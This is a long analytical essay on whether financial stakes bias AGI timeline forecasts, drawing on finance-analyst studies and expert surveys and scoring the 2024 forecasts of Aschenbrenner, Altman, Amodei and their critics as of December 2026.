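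The figures establish beyond reasonable doubt that the forecasts were biased, but not that the planners lied. The study compared planners' estimates with actual outcomes, not with disinterested planners' estimates for the same projects, so it cannot show how much a stake adds to ordinary optimism. Flyvbjerg later gave more weight to optimism. In work with Bester, which the blog Conversable Economist summarised in *Infrastructure Projects History of Understated Costs and Overstated Benefits* (2021), he attributed overruns to planners repeatedly underestimating things they know well, such as bad weather, geology and changes of plan. In the view of a commentary on the 2002 study in Access Magazine (2016), deliberate falsifiers were less common than people who sincerely believed their own promises of low costs and high passenger numbers.

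A third explanation is that governments tend to select projects whose costs have been underestimated. Suppose two railway lines would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate one at $80 million and the other at $120 million. The government builds the one that looks cheaper, and it runs 25% over budget. The other estimate was too high by the same amount, but nobody finds out because that line isn't built. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the types of project with the largest overruns also tend to bring the most disappointing benefits. Selection would also explain this, since governments choose projects that look both cheap and useful. But for selection alone to explain the 86%, governments would have to reject a great many overpriced proposals for each project they build.

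AGI forecasts are selected in a similar way, because investors choose among companies as governments choose among railway lines. In 2024, a founder who expected AGI in 2060 would have had trouble raising billions to build it, so forecasts from the best-funded companies would tend to give early dates.

### Where AGI forecasts meet the conditions for bias

Bias in these fields tends to be largest when the outcome is distant, the claim is vague and the forecaster faces little penalty for being wrong. The evidence is strongest for vagueness, and comes from comparing recommendations with growth forecasts and the conclusions of drug trials with their results. The effect of distance is harder to isolate because claims about distant outcomes are usually vague too. The evidence on penalties is mostly indirect, since nobody has randomly assigned penalties to forecasters, but managers seem to have been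 more careful when investors could catch them.

The three forecasts from 2024 meet these conditions to different degrees:

| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the forecast date | Three and a half years | Five and a half to fourteen years | Fifteen months at the earliest, with no latest date |
| Clarity of the claim | A year and a rough definition, but no probability | A loose date, no definition and no probability | A detailed definition, but a date that "could" apply |
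| Likely cost of being wrong | Reputation, and perhaps future investors | Some awkwardness with investors | Some awkwardness with investors |

Altman's forecast is the closest to a stock recommendation, so the evidence from finance gives most reason to distrust it. Aschenbrenner's forecast of 2027 is more like a five-year growth forecast, for which Lin and McNichols found only a small gap between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. Amodei defined his system carefully enough for people to recognise it, but he commits to very little by saying "as early as 2026".

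AI companies also make short-range forecasts, such as a model's score on a particular test or the company's revenue over the next twelve months, which resemble forecasts of next year's earnings. The finance studies suggest that a financial stake distorts these less than long-range forecasts, or distorts them downwards, so readers have reason to treat an executive's short-range numbers differently from the same executive's AGI date.

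Several features of stock analysis have no counterpart in AGI forecasting. An analyst forecasts the same companies year after year. In the 1990s, a magazine also asked more than 750 money managers and institutions to rank analysts, partly on their earnings forecasts and stock picks, and banks used the rankings to set pay. This gave analysts a reason to be accurate, which conflicted with the bank's interest in pleasing clients. AGI will arrive at most once, and by then an executive may have raised all the money the company needed. Because of these differences, the finance studies may understate how much financial stakes bias AGI forecasts.

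In other ways, the comparison with analysts may overstate the bias in insiders' AGI forecasts. The analysts faced unusually direct pressure from identifiable clients and from bankers who influenced their bonuses, whereas nobody seems to have told Aschenbrenner which year to forecast for AGI. He had also reached his general view before he had a fund, while many of the analysts already worked for banks when they first formed an opinion of the companies they covered.

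The people being compared are also more alike in finance than in AGI forecasting. Two analysts who cover the same company read the same accounts and have similar training. An engineer at OpenAI and a sceptical professor differ in what they have seen, whom they talk to and what they believed at the start, so a gap between the dates they forecast for AGI could have many causes besides money.

None of the effect sizes can be converted into years either. To find out how far a stake might shift an AGI date, researchers have to compare the dates given by people with a stake in AI to those given by people without one.

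## Whether people with stakes in AI give earlier dates

The heads of AI companies forecast AGI much sooner than most experts do. It is hard to tell whether their stakes explain this, because surveys seldom break down AGI dates by employer and the main ones don't report what respondents own. Existing comparisons show an old gap between AGI researchers and everyone else, but no clear gap between industry staff and other experts.

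### Predictions from before the money

For several years, the best-known finding was that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive looked just like other people's. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported this in *How We're Predicting AI* after collecting 95 predictions. In both groups, the most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

That comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that the column they had read as "expert or not" actually recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction. The futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks therefore appeared on both sides. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field:

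| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years away | Predictions more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to put AI 10 to 25 years away, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

Müller and Bostrom (2016) found a similar difference in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among 72 people from AGI conferences and 2050 among 29 of the most-cited AI researchers.

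AGI researchers had a stake, since their careers depended on other people thinking AGI was possible. But hardly anyone had made a fortune from AGI by 2012, so money is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Selection is a better explanation, because someone who thought AGI was a century away would have had little reason to spend a career on it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are also more likely to be published. If a gap this size existed before the money arrived, a similar gap today would not show that the money caused it.

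### The largest survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked 1,714 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047.

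Grace and colleagues broke these dates down by region, experience, citations and conference, but not by employer. They did compare industry with academia on whether such machines would be good for humanity. The median respondent in industry gave a 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia. The median chance given for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both groups.

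For a random sample of 369 respondents, the team also looked up personal details, including whether they worked in industry, and checked whether these were related to their views on when the machines would arrive or how things would turn out. Most were not. The one difference in dates that they describe is that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected the machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. A gap that large between industry and academia would probably have shown up, but a gap of two or three years could easily have gone unnoticed.

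"Industry" is also a poor measure of a stake in AGI, because it covers a researcher at a car company as well as one with shares in OpenAI. People in industry were less likely to take part, and their share of respondents was only 61% as large as their share of non-respondents.

The survey shows how much a question's wording can affect the forecast. Respondents who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of a milestone put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put the same milestone 34 years away. The forecast was 2047 when the question was about automating every task, but 2116 when it was about automating every occupation. An executive in an interview and a professor filling in a questionnaire are answering different questions, so even a 20-year gap between their forecasts may have little to do with money.

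### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, started a better survey in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its first three rounds. The panel answers a new set of questions roughly every month and will do so for at least three years. It began with 339 experts:

- 76 computer scientists
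- 76 people in the AI industry
- 68 economists
- 119 policy researchers

The institute also surveys 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. It pays experts about $167 a survey and offers prizes for accuracy, which gives them some reason to answer honestly.

The panel expected much slower progress than company leaders did. In January 2025, Amodei said that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Murphy and colleagues asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI would outdo any human software engineer and complete years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected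 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" and 28% "slow". This is a forecast of other people's opinions, so it is only roughly equivalent to a 23% chance of rapid progress. Members of the public, who mostly have no stake in AI companies beyond a pension, expected 26% to choose "rapid".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the dates the panel gave for AGI itself in spring 2026. To qualify, a system on sale had to outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their peers. It had to do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039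 and a 75% chance by 2065. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the probability reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The median expert's date is about 30 years later than Amodei's. Part of this gap comes from the definition, which requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and the agreement of a majority of experts. Superforecasters, who have little professional reason to talk AI up or down, gave 2047, slightly earlier than the experts. If careers in AI led people to give much earlier dates, you would expect the experts' date to be the earlier one.

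Leaders with large stakes also disagree with each other. In August 2025 Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected AGI between 2030 and 2035. He may have felt less pressure to impress investors because Google can pay for research out of its profits. But Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, in the same month of 2025 that they argued on a podcast that AGI was still decades away. Such a late date was presumably harder to sell to investors than an earlier one.

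### Industry staff against other experts

Murphy and colleagues tested whether experts' forecasts depended on where they worked. They took 68 forecasts for which it was clear which answer meant faster progress and compared each pair of the four expert groups on each one, making 408 comparisons. Only 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. They concluded that the results cast doubt on the popular idea that employees of AI companies expect faster progress than other experts.

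This is the best evidence against a general effect of working in AI, but the groups are small. With 76 people in each of two groups, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it is at least about 0.45 standard deviations. Lin and McNichols found a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation between the share recommendations of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. The panel could easily miss an effect that large, at least on any single question.

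The test is even weaker for insiders. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the main results don't report their forecasts separately. Even with separate forecasts, a comparison with the 76 computer scientists would reliably detect only gaps of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Staff at leading AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who took part, and the ones who declined may have had the most to gain or the strictest employers. The institute's report on the 2026 AGI question doesn't split forecasts by employer either.

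More than 300 people with more obvious stakes answered an informal, anonymous survey at the Cerebral Valley conference. Most were founders of AI companies, and investors were the next largest group. Asked when an expert committee would declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, respondents most often answered 2030, according to *Cerebral valley conference ai anonymous survey*. That is 20 years before the panel's median, although the committee would be applying a different test, set by a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI.

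Because the vote was anonymous, founders could not use their answers to raise money. The result suggests that many people in the business do expect AGI soon and are not just saying so to investors, though it doesn't show how they came to expect it.

### Four explanations for the same gap

Suppose a survey did find that insiders expect AGI in 2030 and similar researchers elsewhere expect it in 2040. At least four different histories could have produced those answers:

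| Explanation | Date before joining | Date while holding the stake | Date after giving it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: early believers join | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Learning: insiders see better evidence | 2040 | 2030 | 2030 |
| Sales talk: insiders say what pays | 2040 | 2030 | 2040 |
| Motivated belief: the stake changes what insiders think | 2040 | 2030 | 2030 at first, perhaps later with time |

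The last two rows are both forms of influence. A survey taken on one day records only the third column, which is 2030 under all four explanations, so a larger sample would not help tell them apart. The other two columns are more informative, and a few well-known people have supplied some of the information for them.

### Two people who left

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of fast progress, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. By the time he resigned in April 2024, he thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2027. He left without signing OpenAI's exit papers, putting at risk shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

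Once he was ready to lose his shares, he no longer had a reason to support their value by saying 2027, but he kept that date for the rest of 2024. He had moved it to 2028 by April 2025, when he and his co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*, and that November he said "around 2030". This change went against his remaining stake, his reputation, which now rested on a scenario with an earlier year in its title. In early 2026 he moved his date forward again.

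His later changes look like responses to news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the median dates of more than a dozen forecasters, including Kokotajlo, Amodei, Hassabis and the academic Yoshua Bengio, at four points from 2023 to April 2026. Only one of them moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 made it earlier. People with very different stakes moved in the same direction at the same time, as you would expect if they were mostly reacting to the same AI models. A stake could still explain why one person's dates are always earlier than another's.

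Kokotajlo's case is evidence against the sales-talk explanation, but not against the other three. It is also less clear-cut than it first appears, because he was willing to give up the money but may not have had to. In May 2024 OpenAI said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, shortened his forecast for general-purpose AI while he still worked at Google. In March 2023, he told CBS that he had until recently thought it was 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might be 20 years or less. He left Google that spring so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. A few days after his departure became public, he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

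Geoffrey Hinton did not move his AGI date back after giving up his Google salary, so sales talk does not explain his forecast well either. The timing of his change best fits learning from new evidence, because he had spent decades in the field without expecting AGI soon and changed his mind as language models improved. But he had worked for Google for ten years by then, and resigning did not require him to sell any shares he owned. He also became the most famous scientist warning about AI, a role in which an early date attracts more attention than a late one.

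These are only two cases, and both men became better known by leaving with a warning. An employee who left an AI company and decided that AGI was 40 years away would be unlikely to appear in the news. Sutskever's account of scaling changed when his stake did, but Aschenbrenner had changed his mind at least a year before he had a fund.

### What a prospectus and private emails can show

Another way to look for sales talk is to compare people's usual public statements with what they say when a false statement would harm them more, or when they don't expect the public to hear it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar made a similar comparison for stock analysts and found that their recommendations and earnings forecasts pointed in opposite directions.

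Exaggerating in a share prospectus, the document a company must give investors before it sells shares to the public, is much riskier than exaggerating in an essay. American investors can sue over false or misleading statements in a prospectus. Companies usually get some legal protection for forecasts, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from the main protection. The Supreme Court also held in 2015 that a statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not sincerely hold it, so an executive who put a date for AGI in a prospectus without believing it would risk a lawsuit.

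Readers can compare Anthropic's 2026 prospectus with Amodei's essays in this way. A firm date in a prospectus is good evidence that the company's leaders believe it, but a missing date is only weak evidence that they don't, because a careful lawyer would delete even a sincere forecast. Long warnings that the technology may disappoint are also weak evidence of doubt, since nearly every company includes them.

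Lawyers don't vet private emails the way they vet public statements. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public many of its founders' early messages, and most of the best-known ones are about money, control and the threat from Google. But in one from July 2017, a co-founder told Musk that in as little as four years, OpenAI might have enough computing power for a single overnight experiment to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years. Together, these estimates put AGI between 2023 and 2025 at the earliest.

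OpenAI had been more cautious in public. Its launch announcement in December 2015 said it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. So at least one founder was bolder in private than the company was in public. Analysts did the reverse when they praised shares they privately doubted. But Musk was OpenAI's main source of money at the time, and the email argued that OpenAI needed far more computing power, so it was also a pitch to an investor of sorts. A diary, or a founder's message to a colleague with no money to give, would be better evidence.

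These messages also date from when OpenAI was a small non-profit, and they show that its founders had early dates in mind long before the 2024 funding round. That supports the selection explanation, but it doesn't establish what Altman privately expected when he wrote "a few thousand days" seven years later.

### A study that would separate the explanations

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to follow the same forecasters for years and record both their predictions and their holdings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes that asking the same people repeatedly can help separate real changes of mind from noise. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel already runs repeated surveys of this kind. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 of its experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040, and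 the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 out of 10. To distinguish the explanations, the panel would need more insiders and a confidential record of their holdings.

Recruiting insiders seems feasible. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) treated employees of AI companies as a separate group in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, alongside economists, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public, though they asked about the economy.

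The study would work roughly like this:

1. Recruit AI researchers before they choose an employer, for example in the last year of a doctorate, and ask for their AGI dates under one fixed definition.
2. Ask again every few months, in confidence, and pay for accuracy on related questions that resolve within a year or two.
3. Record each change in job, shares and fund investments, with its date.
4. Collect what the same people say about AGI in public.

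If future insiders already gave earlier dates as students, the likely explanation would be selection, meaning that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join AI companies. If their dates moved only after they joined, the cause would be either what they learned there or the influence of their financial stake. Researchers could separate these two by comparing colleagues who see the same unreleased models but own very different amounts of stock. For example, an engineer who joined a start-up in its first year may hold fifty times as many shares as one who joined last month. A gap between their dates would be hard to explain by inside information, but the early employee may have expected AGI sooner from the start, so the study also needs their dates from before they joined. A gap between someone's confidential and public dates would suggest that the public date was sales talk.

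Changes in wealth that people did not choose would be especially useful for testing whether stakes affect forecasts. Someone may buy AI shares because they have become more optimistic, so an earlier forecast after the purchase is weak evidence that owning the shares caused it. The evidence would be stronger if a company were sold or cancelled a share grant for reasons unrelated to AI progress, and its employees then changed their forecast dates while similar people elsewhere did not.

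Suppose employees who gain shares move their average AGI forecast from 2034 to 2031 over a year, while comparable researchers who gain none move theirs from 2038 to 2037. Both groups saw the same public news, which accounts for about one year of the employees' three-year shift. The other two years are the estimated effect of the shares.

The difficulty is that the panel started with only 20 people from the five leading companies. If changes in individual forecasts over a year have a standard deviation of five years, researchers would need about 100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a two-year effect, and about 400 in each to detect a one-year effect.

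## How the 2024 forecasts stood by December 2026

By December 2026, two and a half years after Aschenbrenner's essay, enough deadlines had passed to start checking which forecasters were more accurate. Aschenbrenner predicted AI capabilities better than most forecasters with little financial stake, who expected progress much too late. He was too early on revenue, and most of his political forecasts look wrong so far. The forecasts of AGI itself can't be settled yet, because Amodei's is the only headline date that has nearly arrived, and he hedged it.

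### Rules for scoring

Four rules keep the comparison fair:

- A forecast needs a date and an outcome that a stranger could check.
- The published wording counts, including the hedges.
- A forecast gets no score before its deadline, however good or bad it looks.
- Insiders, doubters and everyone else face the same standard.

These rules exclude many claims, including Aschenbrenner's correct claim that electricity would limit data centres more than chips would, because he was describing a problem that he thought already existed. They also exclude Marcus's argument that scaling will not lead to AGI, because it has no deadline and so can never fail. Read strictly, "by 2027" means before 1 January 2027, but *Situational Awareness* follows its trends "through the end of 2027", so this section uses the later date.

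Essayists also choose which questions to answer. Surveys avoid this by fixing the questions in advance. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* uses a survey that the AI Digest ran on the year's progress. It begins with the complaint that many papers call AI progress fast, but few people say how fast or whether anyone predicted it. One of its three partners, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* and so has a reputation at stake, but that matters less when the questions are fixed.

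The forecasters with little stake come from the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the forecasting website Metaculus, and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the tournament in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The survey and the tournament predate the 2024 essays, so their forecasters had less evidence than the insiders did.

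| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Nvidia's revenue passes $200 billion | 2025 | About $216 billion | None |
| Aschenbrenner | World AI investment of about $500 billion | 2026 | About $765 billion | Too low |
| Aschenbrenner | A technology giant earns $100 billion a year from AI | Mid-2026 | No sign of it | Too early |
| Aschenbrenner | AI outpaces "many college graduates" | 2025/26 | True on tests | None |
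| Aschenbrenner | AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
| Amodei | Powerful AI "could" come as early as 2026 | None | Partly here | Cannot fail |
| Altman | Superintelligence in "a few thousand days" | 2030 to 2038 | Open | Not yet due |
| Marcus | No massive advance in AI | End of 2024 | Mostly true | Little |
| Marcus | AI cannot do eight of ten hard tasks | End of 2027 | Open | Not yet due |
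| Narayanan and colleagues | Rapid gains from letting models think longer | "Short term" | True | None |
| AI researchers (2023) | AI solves a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2050 | Happened in 2026 | 24 years late |
| Persuasion Tournament (2022) | AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2030 or 2035 | Happened in 2025 | 5 or 10 years late |
| Metaculus (December 2024) | Even chance of AGI | About 2031 | Open | Not yet due |

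### Aschenbrenner on money and machines

Aschenbrenner's most specific forecast was one of his best. In a note to the chapter on data centres, he wrote that Wall Street analysts seemed to expect Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be $120 billion to $130 billion, and that it was "pretty obvious" it would be over $200 billion. Nvidia's revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2026 was about $216 billion. Aschenbrenner had bet on Nvidia in 2023, which made him an interested party, and his forecast was much closer than the one he attributed to the analysts.

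He underestimated total spending. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and Goldman Sachs puts it at $765 billion. The bank modeled that figure from estimates of Nvidia's sales rather than counting money spent. His figures double every year, so the bank's estimate puts spending about seven months ahead of his schedule (the base-2 logarithm of 765/500 is 0.61, or 0.61 years).

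He also forecast $1 trillion a year by 2027. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* reports that American spending on software, computers and data centres has passed $1 trillion a year, but this doesn't show that his forecast has already come true, because the total includes software and computers that have little to do with AI.

AI revenue grew more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. OpenAI's annualized revenue had doubled in about six months to $2 billion in February 2024. Extending that trend "very naively", he projected that a big technology company would reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Google had not reached that level by May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026). *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* adds up the annualized revenue that AI vendors worldwide disclosed for 2025 and gets a total of $100 billion to $135 billion.

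If OpenAI's revenue had kept doubling every six months, the rate assumed in the forecast, it would have reached nearly $100 billion by the end of November 2026. Fortune reported in December that it was about $50 billion, which implies a doubling about every seven months. This slightly slower growth was enough to halve the result in under three years.

How well his forecast about graduates held up depends on the version. On the website he wrote "many college graduates", which is safely true for test questions. When he wrote, the best model scored about 60% on GPQA, a set of science questions, and he expected AI to master the test within "the next generation or two". People with doctorates in the subject score about 80%. By May 2026, according to Dubach, one of Google's models had scored 94.3%. The PDF version omits "many" and is harder to judge, because most graduates' jobs involve a lot that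 no exam measures.

Dubach's review of the whole essay, which covers events up to 21 May 2026, finds that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts had come true, had gained support or were on track, while most of the political ones had not happened or had gone into reverse. Aschenbrenner wanted Congress to spend trillions, democracies to form a coalition and the leading companies to join a national project by 2027 or 2028. Instead, the US government loosened its export controls and announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Dubach thinks the political forecasts did worse because politics depends on elections and changing coalitions, while spending on computing follows regular trends.

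"Gained support" and "on track" are generous categories, and Dubach doesn't count how many forecasts fall into each. Some of the foresight may also have been inside knowledge. Dubach credits Aschenbrenner with predicting models that think for a long time before answering, which did not yet exist. But OpenAI released the first one, o1, three months after the essay, and Aschenbrenner had worked there until April. He wrote that he had relied only on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". If some of that gossip came from OpenAI, the forecast shows that he had good access, which is useful to readers but different from good judgement.

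One of Dubach's doubts is already out of date. Dubach wrote in May that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, had slowed compared with later stages of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict unseen text. METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that errors had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The data come from a company with a financial stake, but they support Aschenbrenner's expectation that the trend would continue.

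### How near 2026 came to "powerful AI"

By December 2026, AI had met parts of Amodei's definition, in which millions of copies work alone for days and outdo Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven with a million-dollar Millennium Prize, in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up his method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

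Mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because computers can check proofs. The evidence from open-ended research is less favourable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a test in which leading AI agents wrote their own research papers, which expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected". Kapoor et al. see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and those whose results aren't.

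AI has not clearly passed a Nobel winner's level in "most" fields, and Amodei's date of 2026 will probably prove somewhat early, though he hedged his forecast so that it cannot be proved wrong. Anthropic later made a firmer forecast, telling the White House in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. That forecast could be proved wrong within months.

In the same month, Amodei made a more testable forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October he said this was already true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. It was not true of the whole software industry, which is what most listeners probably thought he meant. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, so he was right about the direction but too early about the rest of the industry. The finance studies gave some reason to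 trust short-range forecasts more than distant ones, but this forecast overshot despite covering only six months.

### Forecasters with little to gain

The largest errors came from people with little money at stake, and those errors were all in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts from the Persuasion Tournament with what happened. Three of the four AI questions below were about how well models would score on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

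| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasters often measure such errors with the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On these four questions the experts average 0.58 and the superforecasters 0.82, so both groups would have scored better by answering 50% each time.

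That overstates how badly they forecast. These are questions on which AI surprised people, and someone who gives many events a 10% chance should expect a few of them to happen. But the errors all point the same way, as they would if the forecasts were biased. Across all subjects, 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025, and the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well on them overall.

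The experts' advantage on AI may mean that people closer to the technology forecast it better. But the experts also had a larger professional stake in it, so the tournament cannot show whether their knowledge or their stake made their forecasts more accurate.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were further off. Their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but AI reached that milestone in three. They also predicted that AI would take 19 years to be able to do research and produce a high-quality machine learning paper. The rejected papers that Kapoor and his co-authors describe suggest that AI could not yet do this, so that forecast may prove more accurate.

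These misses matter for the debate over AGI because doubters relied on the same survey. In Lawfare, Kannegieter pointed out that AGI a decade after 2027 would still come much sooner than the surveyed researchers expected, since they did not expect an even chance of full labour automation until the 2100s. That date may still prove right, because automating every job requires robots, money and permission as well as intelligence. But the researchers' forecast for mathematics was 24 years too late, so their survey is not a strong reason to reject someone else's early date.

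Metaculus users were the exception, because they had no financial stake in their forecasts, yet their dates were much nearer to Aschenbrenner's than to the survey's. In December 2024 they gave AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2031 and a one-in-four chance by 2027. Their definition also required a robot that could assemble a model car, so 2031 may be too late a date for AI that works only on a computer.

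### What the doubters said would happen

In March 2024 Marcus predicted that the year would end with seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no massive advance, no reliable cure for false outputs, and modest corporate adoption and profits. Most of this happened, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. "No massive advance" is debatable because OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and it scored up to 88% on the kind of abstract puzzles that Kannegieter had cited in August, when the best model scored 43%. Kannegieter's technical objection had no financial stake behind it, but o3's result made it out of date within four months.

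Marcus's other dated claim is a bet he made at the end of 2024 with Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks they had drawn up by the end of 2027. The tasks range from translating mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check, which AI now does routinely, to writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Marcus wins if AI fails at three or more, so he could win even if AI transforms science in the meantime.

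Narayanan and his co-authors made the best forecast among the doubters. They expected rapid short-term gains from letting models compute for longer and warned against declaring scaling dead, and both judgments have held up. Both were also close to the views of the insiders they had told readers not to defer to.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two riskier predictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The rules exclude both predictions because they had no deadline, but a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes the essay's claims about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

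It is too early to conclude that AI outperforms people at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but even full parity would not mean they outperform people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, while the models keep improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial stake in the answer, but anyone can check its objection.

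The persuasion claim has held up less well. Hackenburg and colleagues found in June 2026 that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't necessarily against the giver's interests, so the finding doesn't contradict the prediction as worded, but few people who read the prediction in 2025 would have expected AI to do this well.

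### Where the argument has moved

By November 2026, the best-known academic doubters had mostly stopped disputing that AI would keep improving quickly. Kapoor and colleagues call AI a transformative technology and expect rapid progress to continue. They disagree with AI executives about how soon it will change society, which they think depends more on people and organisations than on the models.

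Medicine is their main example. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will soon cure nearly all diseases. Others reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and his co-authors agree that trials take years but want to know how much time better methods and regulation could save. They therefore reject both the idea that AI will remove such obstacles and the idea that institutions should stay as they are.

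This position is easier to defend than a claim that the technology has stalled, but harder to score as a forecast. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk published by AI as Normal Technology, says the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) causes a sudden break. Many forecasts of early AGI depend on that break, so the exception protects the doubters from being proved wrong, much as the word "could" protects Amodei. The doubters also have a new stake, since they set out their position while launching a non-profit to study the obstacles they describe. This stake is small compared with Amodei's, but donors are more likely to support such work if they think the obstacles matter.

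On capability, the forecasts from the surveys and the tournament were years too late, Marcus was roughly right for 2024, and Aschenbrenner has been close so far. On the economy, Aschenbrenner forecast too little investment and too much revenue. He did warn in a footnote that revenue might lag because companies would need to do a lot of tedious work to fit early models into their routines, which is close to the doubters' argument.

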